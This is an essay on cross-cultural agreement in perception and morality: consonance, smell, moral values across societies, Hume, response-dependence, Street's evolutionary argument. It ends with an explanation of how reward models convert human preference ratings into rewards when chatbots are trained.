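People sometimes fuse two notes played together, hearing them as one sound. In *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations* (2020), Malinda McPherson and colleagues report that both Tsimane' and American listeners did this more often with consonant pairs than with dissonant ones. Both groups fused the octave most often, followed by the fifth, the fourth and the third. Only the Americans preferred consonance, and those who fused consonant notes most often did not like them any more than other Americans did.

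McDermott and colleagues concluded that "consonance preferences can be absent in cultures sufficiently isolated from Western music". *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* notes that other researchers have challenged how far this conclusion extends, and argues that consonance may still have a biological basis. The second point is correct in a limited sense, since an inborn ability to hear harmonicity is such a basis. That ability may explain why so many Western musicians built their harmony around the fifth, but it doesn't give a Tsimane' listener a reason to like the interval.

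### Noticing a difference and liking one side of it

The results with chords mostly fit the rule that people's bodies determine which differences they can detect and their cultures determine which ones they like. *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals* also mostly fits, because it reports that culture affected people's considered opinions of the sounds more than their immediate reactions. The exception is the automatic aversion, which is already a kind of evaluation but seems to be shared across cultures.

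Smell fits the rule rather badly. *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception of 909 individuals* (Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues, 2025) reports how people in 16 regions rated eight smells on 12 scales. Where people lived explained 17 percent of the variation in ratings of intensity, but only 8 percent of the variation in ratings of pleasantness. Culture therefore seemed to influence judgements of intensity, which sound like plain perception, more than judgements of pleasantness, which are openly about liking.

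These percentages measure different things. Drnovsek and colleagues averaged each person's scores over all eight smells, so they measured whether someone tended to find smells intense or pleasant in general. Some of the regional difference in intensity could come from how people translated "intense" or used the scale. Arshamian's 6 percent measures whether societies ranked particular smells in a different order. We can't tell from either study how much culture affects people's liking for smells in general.

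*Simultaneous Consonance* describes two studies of Western listeners with congenital amusia, a lifelong difficulty with music. In the first, the listeners couldn't detect harmonicity and showed no dislike of dissonant chords. In the second, they had a small preference for consonance, but it came from avoiding roughness. These listeners had presumably heard Western harmony all their lives, yet they hadn't come to like a property they couldn't hear. Detecting harmonicity therefore seems to be necessary for liking it, but it isn't sufficient, because the Tsimane' can detect it and don't prefer it.

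How much people like a smell can also change without any difference in the smell itself or in their culture. Kowal and colleagues cite experiments by Rachel Herz and Julia von Clef in which people found the same odour more or less pleasant depending on its label, such as "parmesan cheese" or "vomit".

If pleasantness is a response-dependent property, we need to specify whose responses count. The choice makes little difference for a very rough sound, which both Tsimane' and Americans dislike, but it determines whether a perfect fifth is more pleasant than a dissonant interval. An American who says it is and a Tsimane' who says it isn't may have heard exactly the same thing, and a better recording would not help them agree.

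## Which moral judgements are shared across societies?

Unlike American and Tsimane' listeners who disagree about a chord, villagers who disagree about who owns a cow usually have to settle the matter, so people everywhere need some rules about how to treat each other. Researchers have compared these rules across societies by reading anthropologists' accounts and by asking people to judge particular acts. The two methods give rather different impressions of how much people agree.

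### Seven kinds of behaviour in 60 societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, repaying favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property.

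The study used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' writings, and a standard sample of 60 societies from around the world. The sample is meant to limit the number of societies that copied their values from each other. Searches by subject heading and keyword found 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Coders read each paragraph and decided whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A paragraph counted as approval if it called the behaviour a virtue or a duty, condemned the opposite, or even just mentioned "property rights".

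The coders found 962 moral judgements of these behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an anthropologist reported that people could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of the owner. In seven other paragraphs about Chuuk, people approved of respecting property.

This is good evidence that societies don't praise or condemn these behaviours at random. But few of the records covered all seven, and for the Somali and the Khasi of India, the coders found only one each. They found approval of fairness in just nine societies, partly because they counted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, which left out plenty of praise for sharing in general. Societies with longer records tended to show more of the seven values, so anthropologists probably just didn't write down many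 of the missing ones.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by having a computer count words. They listed words for each value, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for bravery, and measured how often these words appeared in paragraphs about ethics. To check the method, they compared its results with the hand coding of the original 60 societies. The table shows the share of those 60 societies in which each method detected each value.

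| Value | Hand coding | Word counting |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% |
| Group | 73% | 95% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% |
| Property | 90% | 85% |

The computer's list for bravery also covered generosity, which accounts for some of that difference. The method was even less accurate for single paragraphs. It picked out 579 paragraphs as expressing family values, but the hand coders had found those values in only 110 of them. It also doesn't distinguish praise from blame, so "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. Alfano and colleagues argue that the computer probably overestimated by a similar amount in the other 196 societies, so the values should be about as common there. This argument is reasonable, but it mainly shows that anthropologists wrote about similar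 topics everywhere and adds little evidence about what people approved of.

When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found more exceptions. One writer reported that the Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Another wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa placed no value on fighting and that their heroes were healers. Alfano and colleagues think one value outweighs another in such cases, which is plausible for the cattle thieves, since they were showing courage. But the original coding rules defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that took pride in raiding its enemies' cattle could still be coded as respecting property.

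### Values, rankings and verdicts

Suppose people in two villages praise both loyalty to family and respect for property. A man's brother steals a neighbour's cow and hides it, and the neighbour asks the man where it is. People in one village think a decent man would never betray his brother, while people in the other think a decent man would tell the neighbour.

A coder who read about these villages would record perfect agreement, because people in both approve of both values. Yet the villagers give opposite verdicts on the man who keeps quiet. Like these villagers, people can agree about general values but disagree about how to rank them when they conflict and about verdicts on particular cases.

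Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies rank moral values differently. Family seemed to come before the wider group in some societies and after it in others. The duty to take revenge seemed overwhelming in some places, while in others people seemed to think it more important to keep the group together. But the study could not measure these rankings, because the coders recorded only whether each value was present.

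Verdicts can differ even when people rank their values in the same order. Nearly all of the 60 societies had some form of property rights, but they varied in who could own what, and some allowed people to own slaves. A slave owner and an abolitionist might both rank respect for property first and still disagree about whether someone who helps a slave escape is a thief.

### Judging the same acts

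In a comment published with Curry's paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom guessed that anyone who walked up to a stranger and punched them in the face would have "a lot to answer to" anywhere in the world. To test a claim like this, researchers have to describe the same act to people in different places.

In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked 237 adults to judge seven acts, such as stealing a stranger's money, beating a wife without provocation and bribing a witness to lie. The participants included Shuar villagers in Ecuador, rice farmers in Indonesia and city-dwellers in California. Averaged across the acts, 95 percent of participants called the act bad or extremely bad. This is much better evidence of shared verdicts than the archive could provide. However, the researchers deliberately chose clear wrongs, so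 participants rarely had to weigh one value against another.

People agreed less when the wrongdoer might have an excuse. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, questioned 322 people in ten societies about theft, poisoning a well, hitting someone and eating forbidden food. In one version of the theft story, a man takes another person's bag on purpose, and in another he mistakes it for his own. Across all the stories, the odds of a harsher rating were about five times as high when the wrongdoer acted deliberately or had a motive. For theft alone they were 20 times as high, and for eating forbidden food they were 1.5 times as high.

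Intention made the most difference to moral judgements in Los Angeles and in a Ukrainian village. It had no statistically significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The study could have missed an effect of intention in those two places, because it had only about 32 participants per society and each judged just four of these stories.

Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue that no society in the study disregarded the wrongdoer's state of mind altogether. In another set of stories, one man hits another for various reasons. People in every society accepted some of these as excuses, including self-defence and the need to put out a fire. Barrett and Saxe also describe an experiment in which prompting people to focus on a character's thoughts affected the judgements of indigenous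 Yasawans more than those of North Americans, perhaps because the Yasawans would not otherwise have considered those thoughts.

The same people may consider intention for some wrongs but not others. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people in Madagascar expected incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related. But Barrett and Saxe note that the same people clearly distinguished between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose. British law also considers intention for only some offences, since a driver can be guilty of speeding without knowing it. Barrett and Saxe therefore seem right that societies disagree mostly about which excuses apply to which acts, not about whether intentions matter at all.

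Moral dilemmas are harder, because every option has a serious downside. In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) gave 94 English and 94 Chinese participants two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway train is about to hit five people. In one version, the participant can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will hit one person instead. In the other, the participant can stop it only by pushing a large person off a footbridge into its path.

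Both groups were more willing to flip the switch than to push the person. The Chinese participants were less willing than the English to flip the switch, but the groups did not clearly differ over pushing. Even so, the two groups gave similar estimates of how many people out of 100 would find each action acceptable. Nationality may not fully explain the difference in willingness to flip the switch, because the Chinese participants were 13 years younger on average.

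Edmond Awad and colleagues had earlier found that people in all 42 countries studied ranked such dilemmas in the same order, though people in Eastern countries were less willing to accept the sacrifice. As with smells, the order was much the same across societies but the scores differed. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among small-scale farmers in Nicaragua, so the difference is not simply between the West and everywhere else.

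National averages can also hide how much people within a country disagree. Jiang and Harvey cite a 2012 study by Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö in which 81 percent of Americans but only 52 percent of Chinese participants chose to flip the switch. The Chinese participants were split almost evenly, so they had no shared verdict for the Americans to disagree with. At these rates, a randomly chosen American and a randomly chosen Chinese participant would agree 51 percent of the time, and two Chinese participants only 50 percent.

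Verdicts can also depend on who did the act. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, asked Chinese and American participants to judge 24 offences, such as hurting someone emotionally and failing to apologise. The Americans were stricter when the offender was their own parent, and the Chinese were stricter when it was a superior, a colleague or a salesperson. Which group appears to have higher standards therefore depends on which relationships a study asks about.

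### Laughing in the library

People face everyday choices, such as whether to make a phone call on a bus, far more often than dilemmas about whom a train should hit. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as eating, flirting and arguing, would be in ten situations, such as a funeral, a job interview and a party. The ratings varied far more from one situation to another than from one society to another.

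The researchers also asked participants whether someone who disapproved of each behaviour would object that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate or that it made no sense. People largely agreed that kissing in a job interview would be vulgar and that laughing out loud in a library would be inconsiderate. To measure the agreement, the researchers divided the societies into a more individualistic half and a less individualistic one. Across the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation, the two halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for lack of consideration and 0.88 for lack of sense.

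Eriksson and colleagues argue that norms vary because societies give these objections different weights. They measured these weights with questions such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Societies where people put more weight on protecting individuals, such as Sweden, were more permissive overall than those where people put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, such as Ethiopia. This measure accounted for 57 percent of the variation in how permissive societies were. People in more individualistic societies were also relatively tolerant of vulgar behaviour and relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour, though these effects were small.

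This fits the example of the two villages, where people recognised the same values but ranked them differently. However, the participants were 27 years old on average, and most of those who gave their status were students. Students in Stockholm and Addis Ababa may have more in common with each other than older people in those cities do.

The explanation works less well for changes over time. Eriksson and colleagues compared their results with a survey from the early 2000s that covered 22 of the same societies. They expected people to have become more tolerant of vulgar behaviour, but found the reverse. They suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a way of offending others. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Some norms also changed in the same direction almost everywhere. For example, crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies and flirting less acceptable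 in 18. Some of today's agreement may therefore come from contact or shared trends rather than from each society reaching the same norm separately.

### If the teacher allowed it

Someone in London may disapprove of both stealing and reading a newspaper in the cinema, but think that only the rule about newspapers could reasonably have been different. The American psychologist Elliot Turiel devised a test to tell these two kinds of rule apart. The researcher describes an act that someone considers wrong, and asks whether it would still be wrong if an authority allowed it, or in a place with no rule against it. A person who says yes is treating the rule as moral, and one who says no is treating it as conventional.

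This is much like the community test, except that researchers put it to the participants themselves. It can therefore show what people believe about a rule, but not whether those beliefs are right.

Even young children make the distinction. In 1981 Judith Smetana reported that American preschoolers thought it would be wrong to hit another child even if the school had no rule against it. They were much more willing to accept breaches of school routine, such as not sitting in the right place, if there was no rule. Turiel and Larry Nucci later interviewed children from strict Amish and Mennonite communities about religious rules. Most thought that working on a Sunday would be all right if God had made no rule against it, but that hitting would still be wrong, even though they had learned both rules in their community.

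Turiel concluded that people regard rules about harm, rights and justice as applying everywhere, whatever the authorities say. People in different societies may still call different acts immoral. Wu, Ma-Kellams and colleagues (2025), in *Culture and morality*, describe research by Emma Buchtel and others in which Westerners were more likely to call harmful acts immoral, while Chinese participants were more likely to call uncivilised acts immoral, such as making loud noises. This result doesn't contradict Turiel's, because someone could call loud noises immoral and still think that neighbours could agree to allow them.

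Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues challenged Turiel's conclusion more directly in 2007. They objected that researchers had mostly asked about playground harms, so they gave adults more serious examples. In one, a ship's officer whips a sailor for being drunk on duty. Participants were much more likely to accept the whipping if it happened 300 years ago, when it was a common punishment, than on a modern ship. By Turiel's test, many participants were treating a rule against serious harm as conventional.

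Paulo Sousa and others replied that people may object to harm only when they also see it as unjust. Someone who accepts the historical whipping may think it was a fair punishment at the time, rather than a wrong that the authorities had excused.

Fessler and colleagues, including Stich, avoided this problem by analysing only the acts that a participant had already called bad. They asked how bad each act would be if a local authority said it was "not bad", if it happened long ago, and if it happened in a distant society. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly when they were distant in time or place. An authority's approval had a clear effect in four of the societies. Ukrainian villagers changed their ratings a great deal, Yasawans much less, and Californians were in between.

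Some participants may have been reporting what people in the distant place would think rather than their own opinion. The researchers consider this unlikely, because distance had much larger effects on some stories than on others, but they can't rule it out. They also asked everyone the three questions in the same order, which may have encouraged people to change their answers from one question to the next.

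The results are still strong evidence against the claim that people condemn a wrong equally wherever and whenever it happens. They are weaker evidence against Turiel's original distinction, because people generally continued to call the acts bad. When an act only breaks a convention, disapproval can disappear entirely in another place, as when a British person thinks driving on the right is bad in Leeds but fine in France.

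## If moral judgements agree, what are they evidence of?

The preschoolers who thought hitting would be wrong regardless of the school's rules were moral realists of a sort, as are most adults, at least about cruelty. But people can share a belief for reasons unrelated to its truth, and several philosophical explanations of moral agreement don't require independent moral facts.

Some of the agreement is only verbal. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), granted that writers of every age praise justice and truthfulness. But the word "virtue" and its equivalents in other languages already imply praise, so nobody can sensibly condemn what they call a virtue. Writers still differ over particular cases. Homer's Ulysses, a model of prudence, lies often and sometimes for no reason, while in the version by the French archbishop François Fénelon, Ulysses' son would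 sooner risk his life than tell a lie.

### The key in the barrel

Hume's main subject was art. He thought beauty was a feeling in the person who looks or reads, but he also thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. To explain how one person's taste can be better than another's, he retold a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

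The tasters had what Hume calls delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients that other people miss. They had it before anyone found the key, and finding the key only made it easier to prove. Hume thought that general principles, drawn from works that have pleased people for centuries, could serve the same purpose in criticism. If a bad critic admits that a principle explains his enjoyment of one poem, and we show him that it applies to another, he has to concede that he missed something.

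But the key shows only that there was leather and iron in the wine. Hume also needs to show that leather makes wine worse. A drinker who liked a hint of leather could look at the key and keep his opinion, much as the Tsimane' could hear harmonicity without preferring it.

Hume relies on good judges for that further step. They have good sense, delicacy, long practice, experience of comparing many works, and no prejudice, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste. But this standard is circular if we recognise good judges by their preference for Milton and say that Milton is better because good judges prefer him.

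Hume replied that whether someone is a good judge is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. That works well for practice, since we can find out how many wines someone has tasted, and for delicacy, since we can secretly drop a key into a barrel and see whether they taste it. It works less well for prejudice, because calling a judge prejudiced means saying that they gave weight to something that doesn't matter, and people in a moral dispute often disagree about what matters.

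Hume also accepts that good judges can differ without either being at fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. But he doesn't extend this tolerance to morals. When an ancient poet such as Homer describes cruelty without condemning it, Hume counts that as a flaw in the poem, and writes, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments". He argues that people can easily imagine holding an outdated theory, but can change their moral feelings only with a violent effort. This seems true, but Homer's audience presumably found their moral feelings just as hard to change.

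### Whose responses count?

Hume compared beauty to colour. We call the colour that a thing appears to a healthy eye in daylight its true colour, even if colour exists only in the senses. King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, accordingly treats him as a response-dependence theorist. Such theories start from a formula:

x is F if and only if suitable judges, in suitable conditions, would respond to x as F.

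A tomato is red, for example, if and only if people with normal eyesight would judge it red in good daylight. People can still misjudge its colour if they are colour-blind or see it under a street lamp.

A realist could accept the formula too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* illustrates this with Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Socrates thinks the gods love these acts because they are pious. Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them, and only his view makes piety response-dependent.

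Crispin Wright separates the two cases by comparing colour with shape. Anyone who understands the word "red" knows, without an experiment, that whatever looks red to normal people in normal light is red. But people have to learn from experience that what looks square also measures as square, and where the two conflict, we trust the ruler. Wright also requires that we can describe the suitable judges without assuming answers to the questions they are supposed to settle. Colour meets this requirement, because we can describe normal eyesight and daylight without saying what colour anything is.

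We can't identify a suitable judge of moral questions without making moral judgements ourselves. Suppose we want to know whether a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. A suitable judge would have to know the facts, reason well and pay attention. A callous person could do all that and see nothing wrong, so Wright adds that the judge must accept the right moral principles. But which principles are right is itself a moral question, so we again face Hume's difficulty in identifying good judges.

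King describes a similar trade-off in aesthetics. If we describe the ideal judges in neutral terms, they may still get things wrong, but if we call them "sensitive" or "unprejudiced", we rely on the sort of value we were trying to explain. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent*, raises a different objection to the comparison with colour: a responsible person reaches a moral verdict by weighing several moral considerations, while seeing red involves no weighing.

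David Lewis, whose account of convention appeared earlier, also proposed a theory of this kind. In *Dispositional theories of value*, he says that values are the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He also asks who "we" are. The table uses the example of torture for fun to show how much depends on the answer.

| Whose responses count | If one society came to approve of torture for fun | The view leans towards |
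|---|---|---|
| Members of the society where it happens | It would be permissible there | Convention |
| Humanity in general at the time | It would become permissible only if most people changed | Shared physiology |
| Human beings as they actually are now | It would still be wrong | Shared physiology, held fixed |
| Fully informed and benevolent judges | It would still be wrong | Whatever "benevolent" includes |

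The first answer is a form of metaethical relativism, on which "polygamy is wrong" can be true relative to one society and false relative to another (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Relativism*). It treats wrongness rather like money. Hindriks, in *Acceptance-Dependence*, argues that whether something is money depends on what a group actually accepts, whereas most response-dependence theories appeal to how individuals would respond in suitable conditions. Group acceptance seems to determine what counts as money or a rude word, but if it also determined what is wrong, a society that approved of torture could not be mistaken in doing so.

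Simon Blackburn's objection applies to the second answer as well. He argues that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, everybody would have got worse, and maltreating them would still not be permissible. The third answer avoids this objection by holding the judges fixed. Peter Railton does the same for colour, defining red things as those that look red to normal humans *as they actually are*. If everyone's eyes changed tomorrow, tomatoes might look different, but on this definition they would still be red.

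Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, concludes that defining "wrong" by people's actual responses, held fixed, is a form of objectivism. People first identified water as the clear stuff in rivers, but that stuff was H₂O, and H₂O would still be water if something else flowed in the rivers. Now suppose that people as they actually are disapprove of an act exactly when it causes needless suffering. With their responses fixed, "wrong" picks out the causing of needless suffering, which stays wrong whatever anyone later feels, because the responses only helped us to find the property and are not part of it.

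But any society could fix "wrong" to its own responses, and one that enjoyed cruelty could then call us depraved. Each side would speak truly in its own vocabulary, like speakers of "green" and "grue". *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane, 2026) likewise compares certain moral disputes to a case in which two communities treat different terms as basic. Sorting out the vocabulary would not settle whether we should stop the cruelty.

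Suitable judges might also disagree with each other, a recurring problem that Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls nonconvergence. Vallentyne suggests that if some approve of an act and others disapprove, the act may be neither permissible nor impermissible. This is tolerable for a few hard cases, but if judges disagreed about most acts, the theory would leave most moral questions without an answer.

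### Monogamy and ways of life

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that ordinary moral claims are meant to describe objective moral facts, and that they are all false because there are no such facts. One of his arguments, in *Ethics* (1977), starts from disagreement. Some societies approve only of monogamy and others accept polygamy. Mackie thought it more likely that people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society than that one society has better insight into a moral fact about marriage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* describes this as an inference to the best explanation. Scientists disagree too, but usually because their evidence is incomplete, and it is hard to believe that polygamous societies lack evidence about marriage.

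Realists have three main replies. One is that people may apply the same principle in different circumstances. A society that loses many men in war might let a man marry two widows so that nobody goes without support, while a society with equal numbers of men and women might forbid it for the same reason. Mackie accepted that this happens, but thought it explained only some of the disagreement, because people often react to an act directly instead of working out a verdict from a principle.

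Another reply is that some moral disagreements come from factual error. The people in Madagascar who expected incest to bring catastrophe had a reason to condemn it that someone without this belief lacks. The third reply is that some disagreements come from bias. Slave owners had a great deal of money at stake when they judged slavery, so their views are worth less as evidence.

In principle, we could test these replies by removing the factual error or the self-interest and seeing whether the disagreement goes away. Error and self-interest probably explain a good deal of it. But two doctors can agree on the facts about every stage of pregnancy, have nothing to gain either way, and still disagree about abortion.

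Mackie's example also suits his explanation. Communities partly create the institution of marriage, so we would expect people's opinions of it to follow their way of life. His explanation works much less well for acts such as unprovoked wife-beating, which people in very different societies condemn.

### Agreement without moral facts

If disagreement is evidence against moral facts, agreement ought to be evidence for them. Realists can point to the values that recur in anthropologists' records, and to changes of opinion that have mostly gone one way. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800, and the last country to abolish it, Mauritania, did so in 1981. One explanation is that people gradually recognised a wrong that had been there all along. However, Britain used treaties and naval patrols in the 19th century to push other governments into abolition. Because these changes were not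 independent, counting the countries that changed their laws overstates the evidence.

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) offers a different, evolutionary explanation for our most widespread values. People nearly everywhere think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return kindness, and that they have reason to shun or punish someone who harms them deliberately. They could have believed the reverse, but creatures that attacked their young and rewarded their enemies would have left few descendants.

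Street argues that we inherit tendencies shaped by natural selection, which are cruder than a belief such as "one ought to help those who help you". Chimpanzees seem to share some of these tendencies, which influenced the judgements that people later reached through culture and reflection. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and Street argues that if we had evolved more like lions, our considered moral views would probably have been very different.

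Realists then have to explain how natural selection relates to the independent moral truths they believe in, and Street thinks both options are bad:

- If there is no relation, selection pushed our values around as wind and tide push a boat bound for Bermuda. We could have arrived at the moral truth only by luck, so most of our moral judgements are probably mistaken.
- If there is a relation, the natural proposal is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account, and argues that it is a poor scientific explanation.

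A realist who takes the first option might say that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street replies that we can test a value only against our other values, together with the facts. If selection distorted nearly all of our values, we would be testing distorted values against other distorted values.

The case against tracking is that we can explain why moral beliefs helped our ancestors without assuming that those beliefs were true. We have to mention the poison to explain why it helped them to believe that death caps were poisonous. But to explain why it helped them to believe that they should look after their children, we need only mention that children whose parents look after them are more likely to survive. Street compares such moral judgements to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, because both link a situation to a useful response.

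This affects how much the agreement is worth as evidence. Goldman's formula for the guru and the disciple applies here too:

P(people agree that parents should protect their children | it is an independent moral truth) / P(people agree | there is no such truth)

If natural selection would have produced the agreement either way, the ratio is about 1, and the agreement leaves the odds where they were.

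Street admits that the evolutionary story is partly speculative. It is also more convincing for parental care than for the view that cruelty to animals is wrong, or that a foreigner's suffering matters as much as a neighbour's. People may have reached those views by reasoning from their sympathy for those close to them, which suggests that reflection can move us somewhat beyond the attitudes that selection gave us. But it doesn't show that these views are closer to an independent truth.

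Some realists defend the tracking account. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to it all fail. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) tries to explain the match between moral beliefs and moral truths without tracking. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains, he looks for a third factor that links the two. Two clocks can agree in the same way if one clockmaker set them both. Suppose survival is at least generally good. Natural selection favours creatures that value what helps them to survive, so they will tend to value things that are good, even though the goodness itself had no effect on them.

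Enoch assumes that survival is good, but Street questions our right to moral beliefs of that sort. Reflective lions could assume that killing a rival's cubs is good and explain their own reliability in the same way. Enoch could answer that any defence of a basic way of thinking has to rely on it somewhere, as Quine relied on induction to explain why induction works. This is fair, but bad inductions produce failed predictions, and nothing comparable would show the lions their mistake. Even if Enoch is right, he has shown only that someone who already believes in moral facts can keep believing in them, and the agreement itself still gives a doubter no reason to start.

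### A real problem with several solutions

Communities may also share norms because they share problems. On this functional view, which underlies the theory of morality as cooperation, norms against theft and for returning favours persist because groups do better with them. New World Encyclopedia's *Moral relativism* quotes the philosopher James Rachels making a related claim, that all societies have some moral rules in common "because those rules are necessary for society to exist". His examples are the rules against lying and murder.

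A community's need for a rule doesn't determine which rule it will have. Suppose two herders, Amina and Yusuf, reach the same well within minutes of each other every day, and only one herd can drink at a time. Each can insist on going first or give way. Amina's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Yusuf insists | Yusuf gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Amina insists | −2, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Amina gives way | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

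If both insist, they fight, and if both give way, the animals stay thirsty. The game has two stable outcomes in which each herder makes a definite choice, one where Amina goes first and one where Yusuf does. Without a rule to choose between these, each might insist at random half the time, and then neither could do better by changing alone. They would fight on a quarter of the days and average 0.5 points each.

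Now suppose the community adopts the rule that whoever arrives first drinks first. If each herder arrives first on half the days, each averages 2 points. On these payoffs, a rule that the *later* arrival drinks first would do just as well. The choice between these two rules is therefore a convention, but the problem they solve is real, because no agreement could make fighting at the well harmless.

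A third possible rule is that the elder always drinks first. If Amina is older, she gets 3 points every day and Yusuf gets 1. Yusuf would prefer either of the other rules, but if he alone insisted on one, he would get −2. The community might therefore follow the elder rule for centuries, and even praise it. Their agreement would be good evidence that the rule is better than fighting, but no evidence that it is fair.

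Whether Amina should drink first therefore depends on both the world and the community. If someone dug a second well, nobody would need to go first, and if the community switched to another rule, the right answer could change. We should expect near-universal agreement where few rules would work, as with killing members of one's own group, and more variety where many rules would. That fits the evidence on property rights quite well, since they are nearly universal but vary in their details.

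The functional view is partly realist, because a whole community can be wrong about whether its rule works. But a rule can work well for a band of cattle raiders. The functional view explains why the raiders value loyalty, but it gives no grounds for condemning the raid unless the victims' interests count too, and whether those interests count is a moral question. It is also less obvious what problem some food taboos solve.

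### What would happen if everyone reflected?

These views make different predictions about what people would believe if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought them through.

| View | After full information and reflection |
|---|---|
| There are independent moral facts | Differences shrink, even between societies with different ways of life |
| Wrongness depends on actual human responses | People agree as far as human feelings are alike, and some remaining differences are nobody's mistake |
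| Wrongness depends on each society's responses | Societies may go on differing without either being mistaken |
| Mackie's | Differences continue to follow ways of life, and fade if those become more alike |
| Street's | People agree as far as their starting values overlap |
| Functional | People agree about which rules fail, but keep different rules where several work |

Nobody has all the facts about a real moral problem, but an imaginary case can include them. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 22 percent of philosophers favoured pushing a large person off a footbridge to save five people, and about 56 percent were against it. Since the example gave them all the same facts, neither different circumstances nor factual error is likely to explain the split. A realist can still say that one side is biased or lacks moral insight, or that some moral facts are very hard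 to discover.

Agreement would be even harder to interpret. If everyone reflected and came to the same view, realists could attribute the agreement to the moral facts, and Street could attribute it to the values people started with, since all human beings share much of their evolutionary history. The two explanations would make different predictions about a reflective species that had evolved like lions or bees, but we know of no such species.

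## What do raters' judgements stand for when an AI system learns from them?

Developers who train a chatbot on human ratings have to turn those ratings into numbers, even where philosophers disagree about what makes the judgements correct. They usually apply the same formula to every kind of judgement, from whether a mushroom is edible to whether a joke is cruel.

### From choices to rewards

Suppose a reward model scores two replies to the same question, A and B. Their scores, called rewards, are R(A) and R(B). Developers usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring A is the logistic function of the difference:

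P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual training method, which adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 70 out of 100 raters choose A, those choices are most probable when the formula gives A a probability of 0.7. The reward gap is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

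In both of the following cases, 70 of 100 raters choose reply A and 30 choose reply B. In the first, someone sends a chatbot a photograph of a death cap and asks what it is. Reply A identifies it correctly, while reply B calls it a paddy straw mushroom, an edible species that looks similar. In the second, someone asks for a birthday message for a colleague. Reply A is polite, while reply B includes a mildly rude joke. All 100 raters understand the joke, and the 30 who choose B simply like it.

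The reward gap is 0.85 in both cases. For the mushroom, it reflects how often raters recognise a death cap, so better photographs or training would widen it. For the birthday message, it reflects how many people dislike rude jokes, and the 30 raters who chose B made no mistake.

The difference matters once developers train the chatbot to earn high rewards, typically with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to write A or B, perfect training would make A exp(0.85/β) times as likely as B, where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the chatbot writes A 70 percent of the time, as often as raters chose it. When β is 0.1, A is nearly 5,000 times as likely as B. That is a good result for the mushroom, but for the birthday message it means the chatbot almost never writes a reply that three in ten people preferred.

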